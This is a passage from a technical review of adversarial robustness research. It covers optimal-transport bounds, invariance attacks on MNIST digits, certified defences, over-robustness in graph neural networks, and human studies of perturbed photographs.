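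A larger radius would bring back the problem of the L_p ball. Moving a whole 3 two pixels to the right gives a transport distance of 2 and leaves it a 3. A 3 and a 5 differ mainly in which side the upper vertical stroke is on. If that stroke holds a fifth of the ink and has to move eight pixels, the distance from the 3 to the 5 is only 1.6, so any ball around the original 3 that includes the shifted 3 also includes the 5. The distance is then misaligned with the oracle, and the argument of Tramèr and colleagues applies to it as it does to any fixed norm.

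### The lowest achievable robust error

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use transport to ask how well any classifier could do against a given attacker. They consider two equally common classes and move one class onto the other. The ground cost is 0 for two images whose ε-balls overlap and 1 for two whose balls don't. If C is the cheapest total cost, the lowest possible robust error is

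(1 − C) / 2

When the balls around two images from different classes overlap, the attacker can turn both images into the same picture, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. Suppose each class has 100 images, and at most 40 pairs with overlapping balls can be formed without using an image twice. Matching the other 60 images of each class adds 1 per pair, so the average over all 100 pairs is C = 0.6. The classifier must make at least one mistake for each of the 40 overlapping pairs, so the lowest robust error is 40/200 = 0.2.

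On the two concentric spheres, each inner point lies 0.3 from the outer point in the same direction. Below a radius of 0.15, no ball around an inner point overlaps a ball around an outer point, so C is 1 and a perfect robust classifier exists. From 0.15 upwards, every inner point can be matched with the outer point in the same direction, so C drops to 0 and the lowest robust error jumps to 50%.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the radius. Training stopped converging at L_2 radii above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. In L_∞, the classes were so far apart that the bound was uninformative, which is consistent with the separations Yang and colleagues measured.

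Like those separations, the bound covers only collected images, and it treats the original label as correct throughout each ball. A bound of zero therefore does not mean that a radius is safe.

One of their theoretical results does support changing the distance. It concerns two classes with normal distributions of the same shape and different means. If the attacker's ball has the same shape as the spread of each class, the same classifier is best at every radius. Otherwise, the best classifier changes with the radius, and robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered data. For example, an L_∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can erase any feature whose class means are ±0.1, so the best robust classifier ignores that feature even though it helps on unaltered data. The tradeoff here comes from a poorly fitting norm, but it is between accuracy and robustness to sensitivity attacks, not between robustness to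 sensitivity attacks and robustness to invariance attacks.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also derives the best classifier exactly in special cases. More recently, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to prove central limit theorems, which describe how results vary from one sample of data to another.

### Learning the ground cost

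Since the cheapest plan depends on the ground cost, one could learn that cost from data. A common form replaces squared distance with

c_M(u, v) = (u − v)ᵀ M (u − v)

where M is a matrix of learned weights. Suppose the first feature of an embedding measures how thick a digit's strokes are, and the second measures where its upper stroke lies. Under squared distance, a change of 3 in thickness costs 9 and a change of 1 in position costs 1. If M gives the features weights of 0.1 and 10, the costs become 0.9 and 10. The harmless change is now the cheaper one.

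The work that Ovalle and colleagues cite for their transport framework is of this kind. Kerdoncuff, Emonet and Sebban (2020), in *Metric Learning in Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, combine metric learning with transport to adapt a classifier trained on labelled data to a related dataset. *A Riemannian Approach to Ground Metric Learning for Optimal Transport* (2024) learns M and the transport plan together and reports better results than methods with a fixed cost. *Inverse Entropic Optimal Transport Solves Semi-supervised Learning via Data Likelihood Maximization* (2024) notes that most such methods restrict the form of the cost, and learns a more flexible one from both paired and unpaired data.

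Domain adaptation usually assumes that the difference between the two datasets is harmless, as when the same objects appear under different lighting. Sensitivity attacks fit this assumption, but invariance attacks violate it because the altered image belongs to another class.

### Whether the triplet loss solves a transport problem

Ovalle and colleagues' loss function has no transport plan, although they write in their abstract that they "frame adversarial regularization as an optimal transport problem". The learned distance could serve as a ground cost, but they choose the pairs of images in advance, and the loss includes no search for a better matching.

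The published loss has a looser connection to optimal transport. Pairing every image with its own attacked copy is one permitted plan, so the average distance between such pairs can't be lower than the transport cost. In the first example both are 1.5, but if the attacks had swapped the two digits' positions, the average would be 8.5 and the transport cost would still be 1.5. A loss that reduces the average distance therefore reduces an upper limit on the transport cost. Logit pairing and any other method that pulls images towards their attacked copies also do this, without needing transport theory. The published loss can therefore be described as metric learning but not as optimal transport, and its results, whatever they show about triplets, are not evidence for a transport-based defence.

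### Why the cost needs labels

Adding a real transport term would not have solved the problem of invariance attacks. In the two-digit example, if the attack moves the 3 to 9 and the 5 to 2, the network now confuses both digits, but the attacked points still occupy 2 and 9, so the Wasserstein distance is still 1.5. SAT can correct such a swap only through its cross-entropy term, which uses labels.

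Now suppose someone redraws the 3 so that people read it as a 5, and leaves the original 5 unchanged. A network that detects the change might place the redrawn digit at 9, which gives a transport cost of 4.5. A network that doesn't might place it at 1, which gives a cost of 0.5. The transport term therefore favours the network that is too invariant. If the 5 has also been redrawn as a 3, both networks place one altered digit at 1 and the other at 9. The cost is 1 for both, so the term can't distinguish them.

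A label-aware cost would add a penalty for matching images of different classes. Take the positions in the first table again, but suppose that both digits have changed class and the network has failed to notice. With a penalty of 20, the costs are:

| | Altered digit at 2, now a 5 | Altered digit at 9, now a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 3, at 0 | 22 | 9 |
| Clean 5, at 10 | 8 | 21 |

Matching each digit with its source now gives a transport cost of 21.5, and swapping the matches gives 8.5. The optimal plan therefore pairs the new 5 with the clean 5, and training to reduce the cost correctly moves the new 5 from 2 towards 10. With the original labels, the penalty would apply to the other two cells, and training would move the new 5 back towards the clean 3.

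The transport cost must therefore include the labels that people give the altered images, and the method must leave out images with no valid label. It must also allow the number of images in each class to change, because a transport plan that has to move all the mass would otherwise match some images across classes.

*DeepJDOT* uses a similar cost, which measures transport between embeddings and labels jointly, again for domain adaptation. The new data have no labels, so it uses the network's predictions instead. This fails for successful invariance attacks, because the network still predicts the old label.

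*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) brings in class information differently, through written descriptions of each class. It defends CLIP, a network that compares images with text, and needs no training. When an image arrives, the defence uses optimal transport to match the image's features to several descriptions of each class, aiming to restore the right answer after small perturbations. However, an image whose class has changed will match the descriptions of its new class only if CLIP's image features reflect the change.

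## Does training against small perturbations make invariance failures worse?

The case for replacing the L_p norm with a learned distance or a transport cost depends on the norm causing real harm. Most of the evidence that it does comes from one experiment on MNIST digits, which the same five researchers published in 2019 (Jacobsen et al.) and expanded in 2020 (Tramèr et al.). They altered digits until people read them as different digits, then compared how often defended and undefended networks classified them as the new digits.

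### How the attack alters a digit

The attack doesn't use a network's predictions. Human labels are expensive, and this design let the researchers test every network on one set of altered digits. The L_0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits of all other classes, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
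2. Make altered copies of these training digits by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, slanting them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. People should still read each copy as the same digit.
3. Choose the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
4. Mark every pixel where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
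5. Copy each possible combination of clusters from the 3 onto the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unchanged 8.
6. Score the candidates with a generative network trained to produce digits of a requested class. The score estimates how likely an image is for its class, so nobody has to inspect every candidate.

In Tramèr and colleagues' example, one of the three clusters is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, and the other two only adjust the outline. Selecting clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

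The L_∞ version is simpler because every pixel may change by up to ε, so the attack doesn't need to choose which pixels to change. The researchers first picked target classes that gave convincing results. For example, a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4. The attack finds the closest transformed digit of the target class and moves each pixel towards it as far as ε allows.

The radius ε limits how convincing the altered image can be. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so at ε = 0.3 a new stroke can reach a brightness of only about 0.3, and an old stroke can't fade below about 0.7. At ε = 0.4, the new stroke can reach about 0.4 and the old one can fade to about 0.6, which halves the difference in brightness between them.

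One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

### How often people saw a new digit

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Careless labelling therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

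| Attack | Altered digits that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| L_0, automated | 55% |
| L_∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L_∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L_∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L_∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, the person editing digits by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm, so the automated rates understate how many digits can change class within a given radius. For at least 88% of the digits edited by hand, the distance ε*(x) to the nearest digit of another class is at most 0.4.

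The table's automated success rates for L_0 and for L_∞ at 0.3 are less certain than they appear. Tramèr and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least 70% of labellers agree on a new digit. For the 100 L_0 images, they report 55 successes, 34 images where people agreed on the original digit and 18 with no consensus, which add up to 107. In the 2019 text, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. For the L_∞ attack at 0.3, they give 14 instead of 21.

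The higher figures are probably plurality counts, in which the new digit only needed more votes than any other answer. If so, with a 70% threshold, the L_0 attack succeeded on 48% of images and the L_∞ attack at 0.3 on 14%. The 2019 paper has no results at 0.4, so it doesn't show whether the 37% is also a plurality count.

Each image also received few votes. Forty people each labelled 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 labels spread over 300 automated attacks and at least 50 made by hand, or fewer than six labels per image on average. With five labels, a single vote can change agreement from 60% to 80%.

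### Six networks on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-18 and five defended networks. Two of these defended networks used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one with the L_∞ norm and one with L_2. A third used a sparse Fourier transform to resist L_0 attacks.

The other two came from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). The ABS ("analysis by synthesis") model learns a separate generative model for each digit class and returns the class whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

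All six networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. The next table covers only the altered digits for which a new label won the most votes from people, and shows how often each network gave that label.

| Network | L_0 | L_∞ at 0.3 | L_∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| L_∞ PGD | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
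| L_2 PGD | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk means that the altered digits fall outside the changes the defence was meant to resist. The L_2 network, for example, was trained at a radius of 2, and changing 25 pixels by more than 0.5 each gives an L_2 size above 2.5. Its 27% on L_0 attacks therefore doesn't count as a failure of the defence, but it still shows how the network responds to a change of class.

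The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. Its score is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the table includes only digits that people had relabelled, and among those, a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's answer.

Binary-ABS fails partly because its rounding step erases new strokes with a brightness of 0.3 or 0.4. ABS has no such step, but it still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. One might have expected ABS to recognise a new digit, because Schott and colleagues found that the smallest changes that fooled it usually moved the image towards the boundary people see between two digits.

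Tramèr and colleagues conclude that networks that are more robust to sensitivity attacks tend to match people's labels less often. Their figures at an L_∞ radius of 0.4 fit this well. Binary-ABS kept the original label on 60% of digits under sensitivity attacks and matched people's labels least often, at 8%. The L_∞ PGD network kept the original label on 7% and matched people's labels on 16%. The other four networks had no measured robustness at that radius, and their rates of matching people's labels ranged from 18% to 51%. Three of those four were defended networks, which had become less responsive to changes of class at 0.4 without gaining robustness there.

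The pattern is less consistent for L_0. Under a sensitivity attack on 25 pixels, Binary-ABS was the most robust network, with 63% accuracy, compared with 40% for the L_2 PGD network. But Binary-ABS also agreed with people on more of the altered digits, 47% compared with 27% for the L_2 PGD network.

L_∞ PGD training appears to have made the network more vulnerable to both kinds of L_0 attack, rather than trading one weakness for the other. Schott and colleagues found that an attacker typically needed to change only 4 pixels to fool the PGD network, compared with 9 for an undefended network. On L_0 invariance attacks, the PGD network scored 56%, compared with 80% for the undefended ResNet.

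These scores also count any wrong answer against the network, not only the original label. If a 3 has become a 5 and the network answers 8, its agreement with people falls, but this isn't an invariance error. The table leaves out altered digits that people still read as before, so changing the answer on those doesn't lower a network's score.

### How much depends on the baseline

Each percentage is based on few images. The percentages are consistent with groups of 55 images for L_0, 21 for L_∞ at 0.3 and 37 for L_∞ at 0.4. The undefended network was therefore right on about 44 of the 55 L_0 images, and the L_∞ PGD network on about 31. If the two networks were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance at most about 4% of the time, even under the least favourable assumption about which images each got right. For L_∞ at 0.3, the undefended network was right on 7 of 21 images and the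 L_∞ PGD network on none. If either network had been equally likely to be the one that was right on each of those seven images, the same network would have been right on all seven about once in 64 trials.

The comparison depends more on the choice of undefended network than on chance. In the 2019 version, the undefended network scored 54% on the L_0 attacks, rather than 80%, while the five defended networks had the same scores in both papers. Against the 54% baseline, ABS (58%) and the L_∞ PGD network (56%) did slightly better than no defence. Binary-ABS did 7 points worse, or about four images, and the sparse Fourier network (38%) and the L_2 PGD network (27%) were still clearly worse.

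The L_∞ results changed even more. In 2019, the undefended network scored 0% at a radius of 0.3, so no defence could have done worse. The L_2 PGD network got one image right, and every other network got none. These results showed that networks failed on the attacks, but not that defences had caused the failure. In 2020, the undefended network scored 33%, while ABS rose from 0% to 14% and the sparse Fourier network from 0% to 19%.

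Tramèr and colleagues don't explain the new scores. They identify their undefended network as a ResNet-18, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues call theirs only a baseline, so the two papers may have used different architectures. The 2020 text also mentions baseline classifiers with L_0 scores from 57% to 80%, although its table lists only one. Undefended networks may vary a lot on these images. If so, comparing a ResNet-18 with defended networks of other designs can't separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture.

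### Changing only the training radius

To address this problem, Tramèr and colleagues ran a second experiment in the 2020 paper. They trained a series of networks with Mądry and colleagues' architecture, varying the L_∞ training radius from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks generally agreed with people less often on the L_∞ invariance attacks. The network trained at 0.4 did slightly better than some of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

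They repeated the test for L_0 attacks. Training directly against L_0 changes is difficult, so they used the L_1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, as a substitute. Raising the L_1 training radius from 5 to 15 increased accuracy under a 25-pixel sensitivity attack from 41% to 65%, but reduced agreement with people on the L_0 invariance attacks.

These curves are better evidence than the comparison of six networks, because the architecture and training procedure stay the same along each curve. However, they are still based on the same few dozen relabelled digits.

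The fall began at small radii. Networks trained at an L_∞ radius below 0.1 were already more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one. Yet such training gave no protection against large sensitivity attacks, as the accuracies under PGD show:

| Radius of the test attack | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
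| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.2 failed on almost every digit under PGD at 0.3, and it also missed more changes of class at 0.3 than the undefended network did. A network can fail in both ways because the two attacks change the image differently. PGD searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular network, while the invariance attack makes one particular change, towards a digit of another class. The network's answer can therefore change under PGD but stay the same under the invariance attack.

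This is the evidence for the claim that even cautious radii cause excessive invariance, which the two-sided argument about ε*(x) doesn't establish. Training seems to make these networks insensitive to something more general than the changes they were trained on, possibly faint strokes, but the experiment doesn't identify what. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data may help prevent excessive invariance.

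### A certified network that disagrees with people

The 2020 paper also tests CROWN-IBP, a certified defence from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). CROWN-IBP calculates limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in the ε-ball.

The method starts with the range of values each pixel could take. Suppose one unit subtracts a black pixel from a white one. At ε = 0.4, the white pixel lies between 0.6 and 1 and the black one between 0 and 0.4, so the result lies between 0.2 and 1. The method carries such ranges through every layer. During training, it also uses a second, tighter calculation because simple ranges can become much too wide. If the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the final ranges, no change within ε can alter the prediction.

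Zhang and colleagues report a verified error of 12.06% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. This is the share of test digits for which they couldn't prove that the prediction is correct and stays the same under every perturbation up to that size. Tramèr and colleagues describe the pretrained network they tested as having 87% guaranteed accuracy.

The model gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automated attacks at 0.4, but matched the human label for only 63. The 100 include attacks that had failed to change people's reading. (The paper's introduction lists the agreement with humans as 60%, not 63%.) On the 50 digits altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

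Only four of the model's 100 answers differed from the original label, so it gave the new label to at most four of the 37 digits that people had relabelled. It therefore agreed with people on at most 11% of those digits, compared with 51% for the undefended ResNet.

The overall scores depend more on the attacks than on this particular network. Any network that is constant on these balls keeps the original label, so it agrees with people only when an attack fails to change how they read the digit. The automated attack failed on 63% of digits and the manual attack on 12%, which are exactly the certified network's two scores.

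This result shows that the certificate is misleading, even without a baseline. The proof is correct, but when people read the altered image as a new digit, the guaranteed answer is wrong. The guaranteed accuracy of 87% still includes that answer as correct. Showing that a defence makes matters worse requires an undefended network for comparison, and the 2020 paper gives no undefended score for the digits altered by hand. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested one architecture on hand-made digits from the 2020 study and found 80.0% agreement without a defence and 57.9% after adversarial training.

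### Why the experiment used digits

Testing whether a defence makes a network ignore changes of class requires a network that is robust at radii where the class can change. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues regarded MNIST as the only image task with such networks. Mądry and colleagues had reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, but only 46% on CIFAR-10. The gap was wider for certified defences. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for about 88% of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4, but for only 33% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, a radius about 13 times smaller. Schott and colleagues got only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test of ABS on CIFAR-10, even without an attack.

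The attack also suits digits because, after a small rotation and shift, two handwritten digits can overlap closely enough that a pixel-by-pixel comparison reveals the stroke that distinguishes them. Photographs of two different animals rarely align this closely.

Using digits limits what the results can show about photographs. On MNIST, rounding the pixels makes a network much more robust in L_∞. Schott and colleagues compared the L_∞ PGD network with an ordinary network that rounds its input pixels. The typical smallest change that caused an error was 0.34 for both, although the PGD network was more accurate under attacks limited to 0.3 (88% against 64%). In a photograph, intermediate brightness carries much more information, so a network that discarded it would probably lose accuracy, and the problem would be easier to detect. On MNIST, the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between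 classes allow a network to ignore large changes and still score 99%.

The radii differ too. People relabelled between 14% and 26% of digits at a radius of 0.3, but this is little evidence of whether 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. Testing that requires another way to make small changes that alter the class of a photograph, which generative models now provide. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, used a diffusion model to make such edits and found that robust networks did very poorly on them.

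## Does the same tradeoff appear in graphs and natural images?

Graphs are a cleaner test than MNIST digits because researchers can generate them from a known formula and compute the true label after every change. Photographs are closer to the images that systems in everyday use process, but like MNIST digits, they need human labellers.

### Graphs with a computable oracle

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation, and a classifier might predict a paper's subject from its text and its neighbours. Graph neural networks (GNNs) do this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker adds or removes a few of a node's edges to change the node's prediction. Few people could tell by looking at a large graph whether the node's true class had also changed.

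Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs of 1,000 nodes from a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes by a coin flip and draws its 21 features from a normal distribution around the mean for its class. It then joins two nodes with probability 0.63% if their classes match and 0.15% if they don't, so a typical node has about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. The Bayes classifier uses these known probabilities to calculate the more likely class of a node. No classifier can be more accurate on average, and it serves as the oracle.

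Suppose a node's features carry no information about its class, and it has three neighbours in class A and one in class B. The oracle's answer is A. Two new edges to class B produce a tie, and a third makes B more likely. The table shows how often the oracle's answer changes when an attacker links a node to members of the other class. The columns differ in how informative the features are, measured by the best accuracy possible without the edges.

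| Edges added | Features alone give 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 3.4% |
| Number of neighbours + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

In the 68.4% column, a classifier that kept the same answer whenever three edges were added would be wrong on almost half of the attacked graphs. The problem nearly disappears when the features are enough to identify the class.

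The oracle assumes that every edge was generated by the model's rules, which an attacker doesn't follow. A biology paper, for example, is still about biology after three physicists cite it. In some real graphs, the original label would therefore remain correct, and a classifier would be right to keep it.

### Over-robustness without a defence

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a prediction survives, relative to the node's number of neighbours. They then count only the changes that leave the oracle's answer the same. If R(f) is the average of the first count and R(f, g) the average of the second, where g is the oracle, then

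over-robustness = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

If the prediction for a node stays the same through four added edges but the true label changes at the third, only the first two additions preserved the true label, so the node's over-robustness is 50%.

Every GNN they tested was over-robust, but the measured amount can depend on the attack. With weak features (the 59.0% column) and as many changes allowed as the node had neighbours, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network, a standard GNN. The attack here was a weak one that links the node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. Nettack chooses edges to fool the network and breaks more predictions before the true label changes, which reduced the figure to 11.4%.

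The results show that one network can have both faults at once, as in the two-sphere example. They don't show that defending against one fault causes the other, because the popular GNNs tested weren't trained to resist attacks. Gosch and colleagues leave open which kind of robustness is improved by defences for graphs.

An ordinary GNN classifies a node using its neighbours' features but not their known labels. The proposed remedy is label propagation, which passes the known labels along the edges and uses the GNN's own predictions where no label is known. Adding it cut the over-robustness of the graph convolutional network from 30.3% to 20.9%. Accuracy did not fall, and robustness to sensitivity attacks often rose when the edges mattered for classification. In this case, giving the classifier more of the information that the oracle uses reduced over-robustness without making the classifier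 more vulnerable to sensitivity attacks.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that no tradeoff is necessary when classifying one newly added node. Suppose training penalises ordinary errors, sensitivity errors and over-robust errors, using the Bayes classifier as the reference. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error and makes no errors of the other two kinds, so it minimises all three penalties at once. If the network can represent this classifier, every solution to the training problem is as accurate as possible, whatever the weights on the penalties. The proof needs an oracle that can label any altered graph during training, and nobody has an equivalent for photographs.

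Cora-ML, a real citation network, also has no oracle to give the true label after edges change. Among its papers with a single neighbour, the typical prediction stayed the same through more than ten edge changes. In the generated graphs where edges affected the true label, that label changed, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node had neighbours. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. Label propagation reduced the most extreme cases at similar accuracy.

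### When a photograph changes class

In photographs, replacing an object can produce a change with the same L_2 norm as imperceptible noise. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L_2 norm of 19, and found that random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, while one that responds to every such change is fooled by noise. The same conflict arises in any collection of pictures with small objects, because replacing a small object changes few pixels.

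L_∞ changes can also alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues found partial changes of class at 16/255 and judged from examples that attacks of 32/255 often flip the label. According to Tramèr and colleagues, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images.

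Other simple measures do not solve the problem. The behavioural study *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested pixel norms, earth mover's distance (a transport distance), structural similarity and the embeddings of a deep network, and found that none matched people's judgements of small changes. Of the 32 papers the researchers also surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

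### People looking at attacks on robust networks

How much an image must change before people label it differently also depends on how the attacker chooses the change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes of only 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10, can alter the class people see. They first trained many networks to derive a formula for how robustness grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of generated training images. Their best network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated data.

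To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. The three people were right on about 64% of them. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Roughly a third of people's errors on the attacked images might have occurred without any attack. Their accuracy on these images was 25% lower than on the original versions, which implies that they misread between 11% and 15% of the originals.

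Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), the network and most labellers chose the same new class. The rest showed no clear object, which corresponds to the oracle's answer ⊥.

The 280 images show that a radius of 8/255 exceeds ε*(x), the distance to the nearest image of another class, for at least about 3% of the test set. Because the network changed its answer on these images, they are not invariance attacks. People changed their answers in the same way, so the network was right, but the benchmark counted it as wrong. Leaving out all 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

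Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 that the network classified "correctly", and nobody looked at those. The study confirms that the class can change within the usual ball, but it does not measure how often a robust network misses such changes. Its human sample was also small and came from the research team.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger experiment with 119 online participants, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal. The researchers used a network to design changes to the images with an L_2 size of up to 30. Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart in L_2 distance, and random changes of size 30 do not affect what people see.

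Image changes designed using an undefended network barely affected people's answers. With changes designed using a network trained at an L_2 radius of 3, people no longer named the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers chose the new animal in advance, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a picture of the chosen animal, with changes of the same size, had no such effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

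Participants could not answer "none of these", so some of the 90% may be images that only lost their original content. The 60% is better evidence that ε*(x) is often below 30, but it isn't evidence that the training radius of 3 is too large, because the changes were up to ten times that size.

The changes also had similar effects on people and on robust networks, although they had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second network trained in the same way. This is consistent with the digit experiments, in which robust networks missed changes that people saw, because the changes were found differently. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to find theirs, so they could find only changes to which such a network responds. The digit attack and the diffusion edits of Yeats and colleagues changed an image's class without using the network under test, so they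 can reveal changes that the network ignores.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a study of attacks on CIFAR-10, has a similar limit. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues checked whether an attack on one network also changed the answers of four copies trained from different random starting points. If it did, they concluded that the attack had altered features that predict the class, rather than exploiting a quirk of one network. Attacks on adversarially trained networks altered such features substantially only when they reached a size of about 32/255. Addepalli and colleagues saw labels flip at the same size, so robust networks respond to some changes large enough to alter the class. But because the copies share their training, this test cannot detect a change that all of them ignore.

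### Pictures of what a network ignores

Another approach is to look for very different images that produce the same response in a network. A model metamer is an artificial image that gives nearly the same values as a natural image at a chosen layer. This resembles the metameric sampling of Jacobsen and colleagues, but it does not require a network that can run backwards. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues, who found that people could not recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise.

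Tausani and colleagues' own method, stretch-and-squeeze, searches further from the original image. It starts with one output unit of the network, such as the unit for "cup", and a reference image that strongly activates it. A generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and an evolutionary search adjusts the numbers to move this image as far as possible from the reference, either in pixels or in the values of a chosen inner layer, while keeping the output unit's response the same. The search needs no gradients, so it could also work on recordings from a brain.

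For a robust ResNet-50, stretching in pixel space produced pictures at an average L_2 distance of 271 from the reference, about twice the typical distance between ImageNet pictures. The unit's response to them was 34% lower than to the reference. The pictures differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. Stretching at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching at a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

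The researchers then asked 25 people to sort such pictures into 12 categories. People recognised the robust network's pictures more easily at all three stages, but the advantage shrank with depth. When the stretching took place in deeper layers, the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise, while the standard network's became easier. The robust network's decline may be specific to training with the L_2 norm. For a network trained with L_∞, recognition stayed high or improved with depth, although that test used other robust networks as observers instead of people.

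If a network calls a picture far from the original a cup, and people still see a cup, the network has ignored differences that people ignore too. If people see nothing in particular, the network is too invariant in the broad sense of Borji's destroyed images. By this standard, adversarial training brings a network's invariances closer to people's. However, these searches do not limit the distance from the original, and they rarely target pictures that people would confidently put in another class, so they do not test for the bounded invariance attacks that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

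### The set of images assigned to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to measure a class's perceptual manifold, which they define as the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%, then repeat from new noise.

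Their main measure of the set's size is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the samples spread into. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions,

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives 3²/3 = 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 12²/102 ≈ 1.4, because one direction dominates. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It is only a lower bound for the networks' sets.

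| CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 values each | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, though the shrinkage was uneven. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy had much smaller sets for horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from these sets were recognisable animals.

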